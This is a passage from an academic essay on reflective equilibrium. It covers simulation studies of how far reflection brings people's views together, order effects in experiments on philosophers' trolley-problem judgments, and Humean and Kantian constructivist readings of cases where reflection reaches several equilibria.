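In another set of simulations, Freivogel started the model from every possible set of initial judgments for each of 30 random structures. With seven sentences, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 non-empty sets. The median number of starting points that led to a full equilibrium was 870, and the median number of different end points was 22.

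In this model, there are around 40 starting points for every end point, whereas the philosopher Sem de Maagt had suspected that reflective equilibrium might have as many results as starting points. If values are constructed, this convergence might itself be a worry, because people who began with quite different values end up with the same ones, and Maria might ask how much of the result is still hers.

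But in all 30 structures, every sentence and its negation each belonged to some full equilibrium. For any view on the topic, some set of starting judgments would lead the model to it.

The formulas make this almost inevitable. If a person initially accepts a sentence that the arguments do not rule out, everything that follows from it and nothing else, then a theory with that sentence as its only principle scores 1 on all three measures. The person is therefore in full equilibrium under any weights, without revising any judgments. Seven sentences and their negations provide up to 14 such end points, which may be more than half of the 22.

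The clearest case for Singer and Brandt is someone whose judgments about who deserves help are exactly those that follow from the principle that foreigners deserve none. The model would return these judgments unchanged, whatever the weights. It can revise a prejudice only if the prejudice is unsystematic or conflicts with the person's other judgments. Background theories could exclude the principle, but then whoever added those theories to the structure would be responsible for excluding it.

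The range of results is much narrower for a person with a given starting point. Only 8 of 30,879 individual cases led to several equilibria that together contained every sentence and its negation. Freivogel therefore denies that "anything goes" for any particular person. He adds that learning that others have reached very different results gives people a reason to keep reflecting, as Scanlon and the philosopher Folke Tersman have stressed. The model cannot represent this, so we do not know whether such further reflection would bring people together or polarise them.

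### Where the agreement comes from

Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity. Few theories combine a small number of principles with many implications, so people with different judgments tend to adopt the same ones. In the seven-sentence example of Beisbart and colleagues, for instance, one person starts with s3, s4 and s5, another accepts s2 as well, and a third accepts s3, s4, s5, not-s6 and s7. With the 2021 weights, all three end up with the theory {s1} and the same six judgments. The second person now rejects s2 and the third has dropped s7, because s1 covers so much of what each of them believes.

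An appendix to the study repeats the simulations with four other sets of weights, given here in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The first two columns of results cover only starting points that led to a full equilibrium, and only pairs in which each person had exactly one such equilibrium.

| Weights | One person, a single result | Two people, the same result | Compatible, before and after | Similarity, before and after | Median number of end points |
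|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 | 55 |

The last column supports Freivogel's explanation. The number of end points rises steadily from 16 to 55 as the weight of systematicity falls. The two rows with a systematicity weight of 0.20 have almost the same number of end points, although their faithfulness weights differ.

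Similarity, by contrast, rises by 0.06 to 0.11 in the three rows where faithfulness has a weight of 0.10, but by only 0.01 in the other two. So systematicity limits how many positions are available, but whether two people move noticeably closer depends more on how little weight their initial judgments have. Freivogel calls the findings robust, which is fair for the direction of the changes, since no average gets worse. But the gain in similarity nearly disappears once faithfulness has a weight of 0.25.

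The shares before reflection also differ from row to row, because each row includes only the pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium under those weights. Since the rows cover somewhat different groups of people, small differences between rows mean little.

### Selected weights and missing runs

All five sets of weights come from Freivogel's search for settings that produce full equilibria. The dissertation describes a version of this search with ten random structures, 100 sets of initial judgments for each and 276 sets of weights. When account had more weight than faithfulness, 74 percent of the fixed points that were global optima were also full equilibria. For the other sets of weights, the average was 13 percent.

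Searching for full equilibria therefore favors weights that do little to protect the initial judgments. Faithfulness does not outweigh account in any row of the table, and in the main study it counts for only a tenth of the score, so the study shows how much the starting point still matters when the model gives it little weight. This will not reassure a critic who thinks that people cling to their first opinions, because the simulation penalizes abandoning them so lightly.

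Freivogel could reply that a method which mostly preserved the initial judgments would not count as reflective equilibrium. This is reasonable, but it makes a low weight for faithfulness part of the definition. The study then supports one version of reflective equilibrium, and people who give more weight to their initial judgments would need another.

The results on agreement exclude nearly half of the 26,000 starting points (12,379) because they led to no full equilibrium. The 648 pairs with the same single result are 27 percent of the pairs that qualified, but only 5 percent of all 13,000 pairs. Some of the excluded starting points may also have led to the same fixed points as each other, but Freivogel did not count them.

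Leaving these runs out is legitimate when the question is whether fully justified views can diverge. It is less helpful for someone who wants to use the model, because a run on Maria's judgments ends at some fixed point whether or not that point is a full equilibrium. If the model fails mainly when a person's judgments don't fit any simple theory, the remaining cases are the easy ones, and the published figures overstate how much agreement to expect.

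It is harder to tell how the random structures affect the results. Real people share a language and often a culture, so their initial judgments overlap more than random ones do. Random structures may also lack the broad principles that people look for. Both differences would make agreement more likely outside the simulations. But Freivogel expects realistic topics, which are larger, to produce many more ties and end points. He also doubts that an informal method without numerical scores could do better than the model at leading everyone to one result.

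### Citizens with different worldviews

People often need to agree on only one thing, which for Rawls in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was justice. He argued that free societies will always contain incompatible but reasonable worldviews, which he called comprehensive doctrines. He hoped that citizens could still share a political conception of justice, meaning principles for basic institutions that do not presuppose any one doctrine. Ideally, each citizen would accept it because it fits with their other views in reflective equilibrium, and not merely as a truce.

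Rawls did not try to show that an "overlapping consensus" on a political conception would come about. He seems to have assumed that every doctrine must support the conception, so that citizens can justify it from within their own worldview. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, treats this assumption as a hypothesis to test. It may not hold, because a citizen whose doctrine does not address constitutional matters might accept the political conception on its own merits.

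Lohse changed the model to suit citizens with limited powers of reasoning. He argues that Rawls's solution would be of little use if it worked only for people with the computing power to examine every option. The citizens start with an empty theory and use local search, changing one sentence at a time. Lohse's structures have 17 sentences, so a citizen has only 34 possible changes to consider at each step. All arguments in these structures have a single premise, which suits local search.

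The 17 sentences consist of four comprehensive doctrines, twelve particular moral judgments and one political conception. Each doctrine is equally likely to imply, contradict or have no connection with each particular judgment. The initial judgments are also random and concern only the twelve particular matters, not the doctrines or the political conception.

Lohse systematically varied the connection between the doctrines and the political conception. Besides support, conflict and neutrality, he included two other logical relations. In one, the conception implies the doctrine. In the other, anyone who rejects the doctrine has to accept the conception. He could find no realistic examples of either, but kept them for generality. Four doctrines and five kinds of connection gave 70 combinations. He used 100 structures for each combination and ten sets of initial judgments for each structure,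 which made 70,000 runs.

On average, the citizen ended up accepting the political conception in 34.7 percent of the runs, but the rate varied greatly between combinations. The table gives the rates for some combinations that contain only the three realistic connections.

| How the four doctrines relate to the political conception | Runs in which the citizen accepts it |
|---|---|
| All four support it | 74.5% |
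| Two support it, two conflict with it | 37.6% |
| Two support it, one is neutral, one conflicts with it | 33.8% |
| Two support it, two are neutral | 32.7% |
| All four are neutral | 0% |
| All four conflict with it | 0% |

When two doctrines support the conception, the acceptance rate is about half of what it is when all four do, and it hardly matters whether the other two are neutral or hostile. This is what one would expect if citizens accept the conception only through the doctrine they end up with. Even with unanimous support, a quarter of the runs end without acceptance, probably because many citizens do not adopt any doctrine. Over all 70 combinations, 37 percent of runs end with a theory consisting only of particular judgments.

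The two unrealistic connections had the strongest effects. If rejecting any one of three or four of the doctrines commits a citizen to the political conception, nearly everybody accepts that conception. Lohse's explanation is that citizens reject more doctrines than they accept in most runs, since the doctrines usually disagree about particular cases. The overall average of 34.7 percent includes these combinations, so it is not an estimate for any real society.

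Lohse says the results seem to confirm Rawls's hypothesis, and finds this worrying because it sets such a high standard for a stable society. But the simulation's design largely determines the result for neutral doctrines. The political conception has no connection with any particular judgment, and no citizen accepts it at the start, so citizens have no reason to accept it apart from their doctrines. If no doctrine implies it, accepting it would only worsen the match between a citizen's judgments and theory.

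Lohse recognises this and treats the study as a benchmark for more realistic ones. He proposes adding particular political judgments that the political conception can account for, such as judgments about freedom of worship. A citizen could then adopt a theory that combines a neutral doctrine with the political conception, although the extra principle would make the theory less systematic. Citizens who share a political culture could also start with the same political judgments. Both changes would probably make agreement easier, while adding rival political conceptions would make it harder. He also warns that a high rate of acceptance might come from structures that push citizens towards the same doctrine. The consensus would then come from reducing the pluralism that Rawls wanted to preserve.

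The study also shows that the result can depend heavily on the arguments when the initial judgments are random. Lohse drew these judgments the same way for every combination, yet acceptance ranged from none of the runs to nearly all of them. In a real application, somebody has to decide which arguments connect the sentences, and a mistake about one doctrine could change many people's results. Lohse suggests collecting and running the model on data about the arguments and considered judgments that people in particular societies actually have.

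## Order effects and choices made along the way

Even when the initial judgments and the arguments stay the same, the result can depend on the route. Suppose Maria thinks through the costs of the flat twice and starts from the same judgments both times. Her second result could differ from her first for three reasons:

- Ties. Two revisions are equally good, and she picks one at random.
- The order of cases. She starts with rent the first time and with heating the second time.
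- The choice of response. When a principle conflicts with one of her judgments, she gives up the judgment the first time and changes the principle the second time.

In the 2021 model, only ties can lead the same starting point to different equilibria, because the scoring function decides how to resolve each conflict and the person considers all the sentences from the start. Ties have a limited effect, since Freivogel found that about three-quarters of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only one. But someone who reflects without such a model can also be affected by the order in which they consider the sentences and by how they choose to resolve each conflict.

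### Is there a fact about where reflection would end?

In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson argues from path dependence against Rawls's account of wide equilibrium. Nobody can examine every candidate theory and every reasonable argument, so a claim about a person's wide equilibrium is a claim about what she would accept if she could. McPherson objects that what she would accept probably depends on the order in which she met the arguments. If so, there may be no fact about what she would accept in wide equilibrium, only facts about what she would accept after meeting the arguments in a particular order. Even ten arguments can be met in 3,628,800 orders, and McPherson thinks it very plausible that the possible orders would not converge on one ethical theory, or even on a group of similar ones.

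McPherson has two reasons to expect path dependence. First, psychologists have found order effects in moral judgment, where people judge a dilemma differently depending on which of two dilemmas they consider first. Second, citing a 2004 discussion by the philosopher Daniel Bonevac, he says that formal procedures for updating one's views typically have other objectionable features if they avoid path dependence. For example, Maria could make the order irrelevant by giving up every judgment that conflicts with any other judgment she has ever considered. But she would then lose both equal rent and the discount for the dark room, although giving up one of them would have removed the conflict.

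Neither reason shows that different routes lead to different final judgments. An argument may sway Maria more if she hears it early, but that advantage may disappear once she has heard all the others. She might also reach some of the same judgments by every route, and there would then be a fact about what she would conclude on those questions.

McPherson also objects that Rawls lets people's own dispositions determine how they respond to a conflict. He imagines Joe, who notices a conflict between his judgments about capital punishment and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. Rawls's description allows this response if Joe endorses it on reflection. A programmer, however, has to specify which responses are available.

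### A model in which cases arrive one at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate agents who discover new cases while they reflect, as philosophers do when somebody thinks up a new thought experiment. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, so YYYN has the first three features and lacks the fourth. The simulations use five features, which allow 32 cases.

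A principle consists of a central case, the paradigm, and a tolerance. The tolerance is the largest share of features on which a case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. For example, if cases have four features, a principle with central case YYYN and tolerance 0.25 covers YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

Some cases come with an intuition, which is a label marking the case as one to accept or one to reject. Each agent starts with a principle and takes the cases one by one. If a case has no intuition, or has one that agrees with the principle, the agent judges it as the principle requires. If the intuition and the principle disagree, the agent has four possible responses:

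- Change the rule. The agent moves the centre by as few features as possible, so that the principle agrees with the intuition.
- Change the tolerance. The agent raises or lowers it just enough to agree with the intuition.
- Drop the intuition. The agent judges the case by the principle.
- Postpone. The agent sets the case aside. When it comes back, it has lost its label, so the principle decides.

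Most agents favour one response and use it at least 90 percent of the time, while others choose at random. No revision may reverse a judgment the agent has already made about a case. If every available change to the centre or the tolerance would reverse an earlier judgment, the agent postpones the case and drops the intuition.

An agent is in equilibrium when every accepted case falls under the principle, every rejected case falls outside it, and no case remains to be considered. Under the rules, every agent reaches equilibrium after considering each case at most twice. With five features, there are 32 possible centres and four non-trivial tolerances, so there are 128 non-trivial equilibria. If all were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one less than 1 percent of the time.

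### One conflict and several outcomes

Suppose Maria wants a principle for when a flatmate should pay extra. She considers four features: whether the flatmate caused the cost, benefits from it, can afford it and agreed to it beforehand. She starts with centre YYYN and tolerance 0.25.

The first case is NYYY, a flatmate who did not cause the cost but benefits from it, can afford it and agreed to it. Maria's intuition is that this flatmate should pay extra. But the case differs from her centre in two features, so her principle implies that the flatmate should not. The next case is YYNY, a flatmate who caused the cost, benefits from it and agreed to it, but cannot afford it. Maria has no intuition here, so the verdict depends on the principle she holds at that point.

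| Response to NYYY | Principle afterwards | NYYY pays extra? | YYNY pays extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the centre to NYYN | NYYN, 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Move the centre to YYYY | YYYY, 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the tolerance | YYYN, 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the intuition | YYYN, 0.25 | No | No |
| Postpone | YYYN, 0.25 | Not yet decided | No |

The responses in the first two rows both move the centre by one feature, the smallest change that works. However, YYNY differs from NYYN in three features and from YYYY in only one. Two agents who chose differently here and met no further conflicts would disagree about six of the 16 possible cases.

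The choice looks arbitrary partly because the model doesn't represent what the features mean. With NYYN as the centre, having caused a cost counts against having to pay for it, and Maria would surely reject that. Baumgaertner and Lassiter include an option that can supply such a reason, in which agents rank the features by importance and change the less important ones first. If prior agreement is the least important feature, Maria moves the centre to YYYY and no longer has to choose.

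The order of the cases can still change the result. Suppose Maria has this ranking but meets YYNY first. It differs from her original centre YYYN in two features, so she judges that this flatmate should not pay extra. When NYYY arrives, she would prefer to move the centre to YYYY, but this would reverse her judgment about YYNY, so she has to move it to NYYN instead. Her starting principle, intuition and ranking are the same as before, but the flatmate who cannot afford the cost no longer has to pay extra.

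### Ten agents who reflect separately

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with communities of ten agents who do not communicate, and counted the different equilibria they reached. Agents who start with different principles reach close to ten different equilibria on average. Sharing other things does not make up for this, since even the lowest average for these agents is higher than the highest average for agents who share a starting principle.

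This result is weak evidence about path dependence, because the agents started with different principles. The runs in which every agent starts with the same principle are more informative. If ten agents also share their intuitions, they are like one person who reflects ten times.

Even these agents often end up with different principles, and they diverge more as the number of cases they have intuitions about grows. Each intuition can conflict with the principle, and each conflict forces a choice that limits later ones. Agents who mainly change the rule diverge more than those who mainly change the tolerance, as one would expect, since an agent can move the centre in many directions but can only raise or lower the tolerance. However, an agent who changes only the tolerance, starting from a low one, and meets a series of cases that seem unacceptable can end up with a principle so strict that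 it covers nothing, not even its own central case.

A shared ranking of features helps only slightly on its own. The agents come close to agreement only when they share all of the following:

- the starting principle
- the disposition to respond to conflicts in a certain way
- the ranking of features
- the number of intuitions
- the order of cases

Under these conditions, agents who mainly use one response do well, while those who choose at random do worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because at the lowest setting agents have an intuition about only 2 percent of cases, less than one case out of 32, so many may never face a conflict.

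In another set of runs, the intuitions followed a pattern. A case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature, and unacceptable only if it lacked that feature. The pattern led to more agreement when few cases had intuitions, but this benefit had disappeared by the time a tenth of them did. The researchers compare the additional intuitions to noise that drowns out a signal. A simpler explanation may be that no principle in the model can express the pattern. Any tolerance that allows cases other than the centre also allows a case without the required feature. The more intuitions follow the pattern, the more often they conflict with whatever principle the agent holds.

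Counting different equilibria is also a strict test, since two agents have different equilibria if they disagree about even one case. In Maria's example, the two principles still agree on ten of the 16 cases. But the differences in the simulations were usually more than slight. Even agents with the same starting principle and the same order of cases usually ended up with principles that differed in tolerance, or whose centres differed in more than two of the five features.

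### Judgments that nobody may reopen

These results depend heavily on the rule that an agent never reopens a case. Goodman and Rawls had no such rule, since they thought any judgment could be revised. Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend the rule as a simplification that favours the method, because an agent who could reopen cases might never reach equilibrium. They also argue that if agents fail to agree under such favourable conditions, real people will not do better, though they concede that less ideal conditions might promote agreement.

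The rule makes it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, but it may make it harder for agents to reach the same one. When Maria met YYNY first, she had to adopt NYYN only because she could not reopen that case. If she could, she would move the centre to YYYY in either order, and the order effect would disappear. She had no intuition about YYNY. She decided the case by her original principle, and she must still keep that judgment even though she has since given up the principle. When few cases come with intuitions, agents decide most cases by principle in this way. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much the order matters to someone willing to revise earlier judgments.

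Reopening cases would not remove path dependence altogether. In the 2021 model, a person may revise any judgment at any time, yet a random choice between tied theories can still determine which of two mirror-image states they reach. Reopening cases also takes effort, because each change of principle could affect every case the person has already judged.

Courts are supposed to follow earlier decisions on the same question, a deliberate limit on reopening it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter see precedent as one way real communities might reach the agreement that the isolated agents in their model do not. Teachers who tell students the standard verdict on a thought experiment may have a similar effect. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* presents a related model in which peers start with identical lists of judgments and look for the principle that captures them. If they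 don't know what the others think, they all find the same principle only under implausible assumptions that leave nothing to chance. The paper examines how much a soft form of precedent helps when these assumptions do not hold. Precedent produces agreement by giving everybody the same history, so the shared result can still depend on which case came up first.

### Why limited search makes order matter

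Because the 2021 model compares whole theories or whole sets of judgments, listing heating before rent makes no difference. Maria could do something similar in the four-feature example by looking at both cases before revising anything. She would compare the centres NYYN and YYYY, which both fit her one intuition, and her ranking would favour YYYY however she listed the cases. Without the ranking, the two would tie, so looking at everything at once removes the effect of order but not the effect of random choices.

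Order matters when a person can consider only some of the cases or some of the possible revisions at each step. The current principle, itself the result of earlier steps, then determines which revisions are close enough to consider. An early case can therefore lead the person away from a principle that would have been best given all the cases. This need not happen on every topic, since different orders can lead to the same principle. But to rule it out in general, the person would have to weigh all the options together, which is feasible only for small topics.

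People cannot avoid the problem by imitating an ideal reasoner. McPherson compares this to chess. A mind without limits could play perfectly by considering every possible continuation, but an average player who tried to do the same would play much worse than usual.

Even someone with a computer would face order effects if new questions kept coming up. Maria might run the 2021 model on rent this month and on heating next month, starting the second run with her judgments from the first. Because of the faithfulness criterion, the second run would then favor keeping those judgments, so starting with heating instead could change the result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models, because one assumes that all the cases are available from the start and the other assumes that people are still discovering them. The second assumption is more realistic for most of what people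 care about.

### Order effects in human moral judgments

In both models, the person's intuitions or initial judgments are the same whatever the order. Experiments suggest that real people's judgments change with the order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

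A follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar by sacrificing one. The first was always Switch, diverting the boxcar to a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either Push, pushing a hiker into its path, or Drop, pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

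On average, they rated Switch at 3.2 when it came first and at 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The order therefore affected how many people gave both acts the same rating:

| Participants and dilemmas | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
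|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The effect looked larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was also no good evidence that philosophers as a whole were less affected than other academics. The order effect was no smaller among those who knew the trolley problem or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much.

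The evidence that order also affects which principles people endorse is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers given one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 percent of those given the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the follow-up, the shares were 59 and 62 percent, which was not a detectable difference.

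Other research supports the finding about individual dilemmas. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects as widespread in moral decisions and notes that researchers have studied them much less in law, perhaps because they would be so incompatible with legal values. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report that later work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers. Their preregistered experiment tested five framing effects, most of which concern how a question presents a choice. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five who will live or the one who will die. Across all the scenarios, framing influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, though by a strict test only one of the five effects was significant among the philosophers.

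*The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) found no detectable order effect when participants judged the footbridge and trolley dilemmas with an unrelated, non-moral item in between. Order effects may be strongest when one dilemma directly follows the other, though a single null result is weak evidence for that.

One can also see order effects as a sign of reflection. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite these experiments as evidence that people change their moral opinions through such reasoning, while *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*, a 2024 paper on moral progress, questions whether the experiments show this. Even if Kumar and Campbell are right, people change their view of Switch much more than their view of Push. The experiments do not show what people would conclude after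 going back and forth between the two cases until they were satisfied, so the effect might shrink with longer reflection.

Order effects in the initial judgments can persist even when the model weighs everything at once. In the earlier trolley example, the person began by accepting that a bystander may switch the trolley. Someone who had considered the footbridge case first might begin by rejecting this. With Freivogel's usual weights, the best state is the same for both people and forbids switching, so the order effect disappears. With weights of 0.50 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.45 for faithfulness, the best state for the first person permits switching and the best state for the second forbids it. So the more weight the model gives to the initial judgments, the more the order of the questions can matter.

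## What several equilibria mean if values are constructed

One person can reach several equilibria, and different people usually reach different ones. Critics have treated this as an objection since the first reviews of *A Theory of Justice*. Singer thought it made the method relativist, and R. M. Hare thought it made the method subjectivist. D. W. Haslett later worried that the method could justify everything and would therefore justify nothing. These critics were asking whether reflective equilibrium can justify beliefs. A constructivist must also explain what Maria values if the procedure that makes her values has two results.

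### Is the method too weak?

Suppose Maria and a flatmate both follow the method without a mistake, but she concludes that the heating charge is fair and he concludes that it is unfair. Following the method could still be enough to justify both views, even if there are facts about fairness and at least one of the views is wrong, because a justified belief can be false. For example, two detectives with different evidence can each have good reason to suspect a different person.

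Kelly and McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), do not rely on divergence alone. Beisbart and Brun even cite them for the point that different results from different starting judgments are not a convincing objection. Their own argument uses the person who begins with the considered judgment that morality requires killing at random:

1. This person could follow the method without a mistake and still hold that judgment at the end.
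2. The judgment is unreasonable, even for this person.
3. So following the method without a mistake does not make a view reasonable.

A defender of reflective equilibrium could require the starting judgments to be reasonable, but then the justification comes largely from whatever makes them reasonable, which the method does not explain.

Only step 2 depends on whether people discover values or construct them. A realist can defend it by saying that random killing is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that this person fails to see that. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a similar defense of the method. A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, and nobody blames the procedure. This comparison helps only a realist, because the creationist is wrong about a history of life that exists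 independently of any procedure.

A constructivist needs another standard for calling the judgment unreasonable. Humean constructivists look for it in the person's other attitudes, and Kantian constructivists look for it in something that everyone who values anything must accept.

### Several justified views

Pluralists accept that several positions can be justified but deny that this makes every position justified. Goodman called his own view "radical relativism under rigorous restraints". The philosopher Catherine Elgin, who has built a general theory of understanding on reflective equilibrium, requires only that a position be as good as any available alternative, a standard that several positions can meet. Freivogel's simulations support the pluralists' claim that not every position is justified, because a person with given initial judgments can rarely reach every possible view in equilibrium.

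Beisbart and Brun defend pluralism about equilibria. People may reach different equilibria because they pursue different goals, rely on different background theories, start from different judgments, or take different routes and resolve ties differently. In each case, Beisbart and Brun argue, any plausible theory of justification would allow different results. Physicists, for instance, have several rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others by some standards and worse by others. It would be odd to look for a new theory of justification just to choose between them.

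Scanlon adds that a person who learns of a rival equilibrium should look for the step where the two diverged and ask which decision was better. If both still seem acceptable, he sees no threat to objectivity, because "these two views are equally justified" can itself be an objective judgment. In the 2021 model, one can find the exact step where two equilibria diverged, but if that step was a random choice between tied theories, neither decision was better.

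Tersman is more optimistic about agreement. He argues that if people's views are coherent enough, it becomes virtually impossible for one person to be justified in accepting a claim and another in rejecting it. In the model, two full equilibria can contradict each other, so coherence within a small topic is not enough to rule out such disagreement. Tersman could reply that views on seven sentences fall far short of the coherence he has in mind.

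The pluralist defence is convincing for beliefs, but it does not carry over directly to constructed values. Beisbart and Brun point out that two incompatible claims can both be justified because justification does not guarantee truth. For a realist, someone with two equilibria has two well-supported answers, at most one of which is true. But if values are constructed, a value is whatever the right procedure produces, and there is no further truth beyond that, so if both results count, Maria both values and rejects the same thing.

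Constructivism therefore makes disagreement between people easier to accept, but conflict within one person harder to accept. Maria and her flatmate can each be right about their own values, although they still have to agree on how to split the bill. If Maria could reach two equilibria herself, she couldn't explain the conflict by saying that each is right for a different person, because both would be hers.

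### The Humean answer

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Sharon Street holds that something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. The standards for this scrutiny come from what it is to value something. For example, someone who claims to value an end but sees no reason at all to take the means they know are necessary does not really value it.

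Street calls her view Humean because these standards are only formal, and everything specific comes from the attitudes a person happens to have. She accepts that, on this view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing others above everything else would have reason to torture them. She would therefore reject step 2 of Kelly and McGrath's argument if "unreasonable" means mistaken by the person's own standards. We can still condemn the random killer by our own standards, and stop the killing. Street also stresses that real people's attitudes are much more mixed than those of such imaginary people.

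A Humean can also accept McPherson's complaint that reflective equilibrium describes our moral sensibilities and does not explain how moral knowledge is possible, because describing them is the method's purpose. On this view, people who have worked out what follows from their own attitudes have found out what they value. Brandt's complaint that holding a belief does not make it credible also loses its force. Beisbart and Brun have to answer that a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks real credibility reasonably well, whereas a Humean can say that an attitude counts because it is the person's own.

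The 2021 model fits Street's view only partly. Faithfulness and account suit her test, but systematicity has no obvious place in it. In the trolley example, the person gave up one of three consistent judgments for the sake of a single principle. If the person doesn't care about having simple principles, a Humean has no reason to require giving up the judgment.

### The Kantian answer

Kantian constructivists expect the procedure to exclude some results, whatever attitudes people start with. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), Rawls derives principles of justice from a choice among free and equal persons in the original position. According to the Stanford entry, Rawls relied on the original position, not reflective equilibrium, for principles that a whole society can share. He described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral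 truths.

But Rawls used reflective equilibrium to check his description of the original position. If people reach different equilibria about how to describe the parties or what the parties know, they may construct different principles, because the parties they describe may choose differently. The original position can narrow the results only among people who accept roughly the same description of it.

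Christine Korsgaard goes further in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), arguing that people who act for reasons treat their ends as worth pursuing, and that these ends have value only because a reflective being has endorsed them. She concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends, and that consistency requires them to value it in others. If the argument works, the random killer contradicts something he is already committed to, and step 2 is true without any independent moral facts. Street denies that such substantial conclusions follow just from valuing something.

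Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument excludes only some equilibria. Respect for humanity rules out killing at random, but it hardly determines who should pay for the heating. Most conflicts between a person's ordinary judgments are more like the heating case, so a Kantian will often face several equilibria, just as a Humean does.

### One starting point with two equilibria

Case C in the 2021 paper by Beisbart and colleagues shows how different two equilibria of the same person can be. With the paper's weights, both scored about 0.992, and a random choice decided which one the run reached. A dash means the person has no view.

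| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equilibrium with theory {s1} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Equilibrium with theory {s2} | No | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two equilibria contradict each other on four of the seven sentences and agree only on s5. A constructivist can respond in three ways.

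**Indeterminacy.** The person's attitudes settle s5 and leave the rest open, so there is no fact about whether the person values s4 or its opposite. This is the natural answer for Street, because on her view only the person's attitudes could settle the matter. A more generous version would also include s3 and s7, since each is in one equilibrium and the other equilibrium does not reject it. On other topics, though, values collected this way could contradict each other.

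The indeterminacy is surprising because the person began with five consistent judgments. It arises only because the model gives weight to systematicity, which favors simple principles. Without that weight, the person could keep all five judgments, list them as principles and score 1, and no other set of judgments would score as high. With the paper's weights, that position scores only about 0.820. A Humean should therefore ask whether the person wants simple principles enough to give up five settled judgments for a choice between two incompatible equilibria.

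The person may **freely choose** either equilibrium, and the choice makes it theirs. This is compatible with indeterminacy, because there may be no fact about what the person values until they choose. If they choose the theory {s2} and run the model again from the new judgments, the chosen state scores 1 and the rejected one about 0.949, so they no longer tie. But the person has to make the choice themselves. If a program picks one of the two at random and reports it as what the person values, the report hides the fact that there was a choice.

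**A defect in the procedure.** A Kantian may say that a procedure with two contradictory results is unfinished. Some ties do come from missing information. For example, if the model recorded that the person holds s6 more firmly than s3, s4 or s7, it could favour the equilibrium that keeps s6. A Humean would accept this too, because the information comes from the person's attitudes. Beisbart and Brun think that even a more exact description could not remove every tie, because the method weighs several goals against each other and two positions can always come out equal. A Kantian would need an argument that anyone who values anything must prefer one of the two positions, and on many topics there is probably no such argument.

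### Right steps or the best end state

The 2021 paper left open whether a view is justified because the person followed the right steps or because the end state scores best. If values are constructed, the answer determines whether a person can be mistaken about their own values.

Rawls distinguished procedures by whether there is a separate standard for their results. To divide a cake equally, we can let the person who cuts it take the last piece. The standard is equal shares, and the procedure ensures that the result meets it. A criminal trial also has a separate standard, whether the defendant is guilty, but even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. A series of fair bets has no separate standard, so whatever distribution of money results is fair.

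Constructivism holds that there are no values beyond what the procedure produces, so it may seem to treat reflection like the bets and to say that any fixed point a person reaches by the rules gives that person's values. The earlier run is a problem for this reading. It stopped just short of the best state because the rules did not let the person drop s3 from the theory and the judgments at the same time. On this reading, a programmer who allows both changes at once also changes what the person values. But the restriction has nothing to do with anything the person cares about, and the person, unlike a gambler, did not agree to it beforehand.

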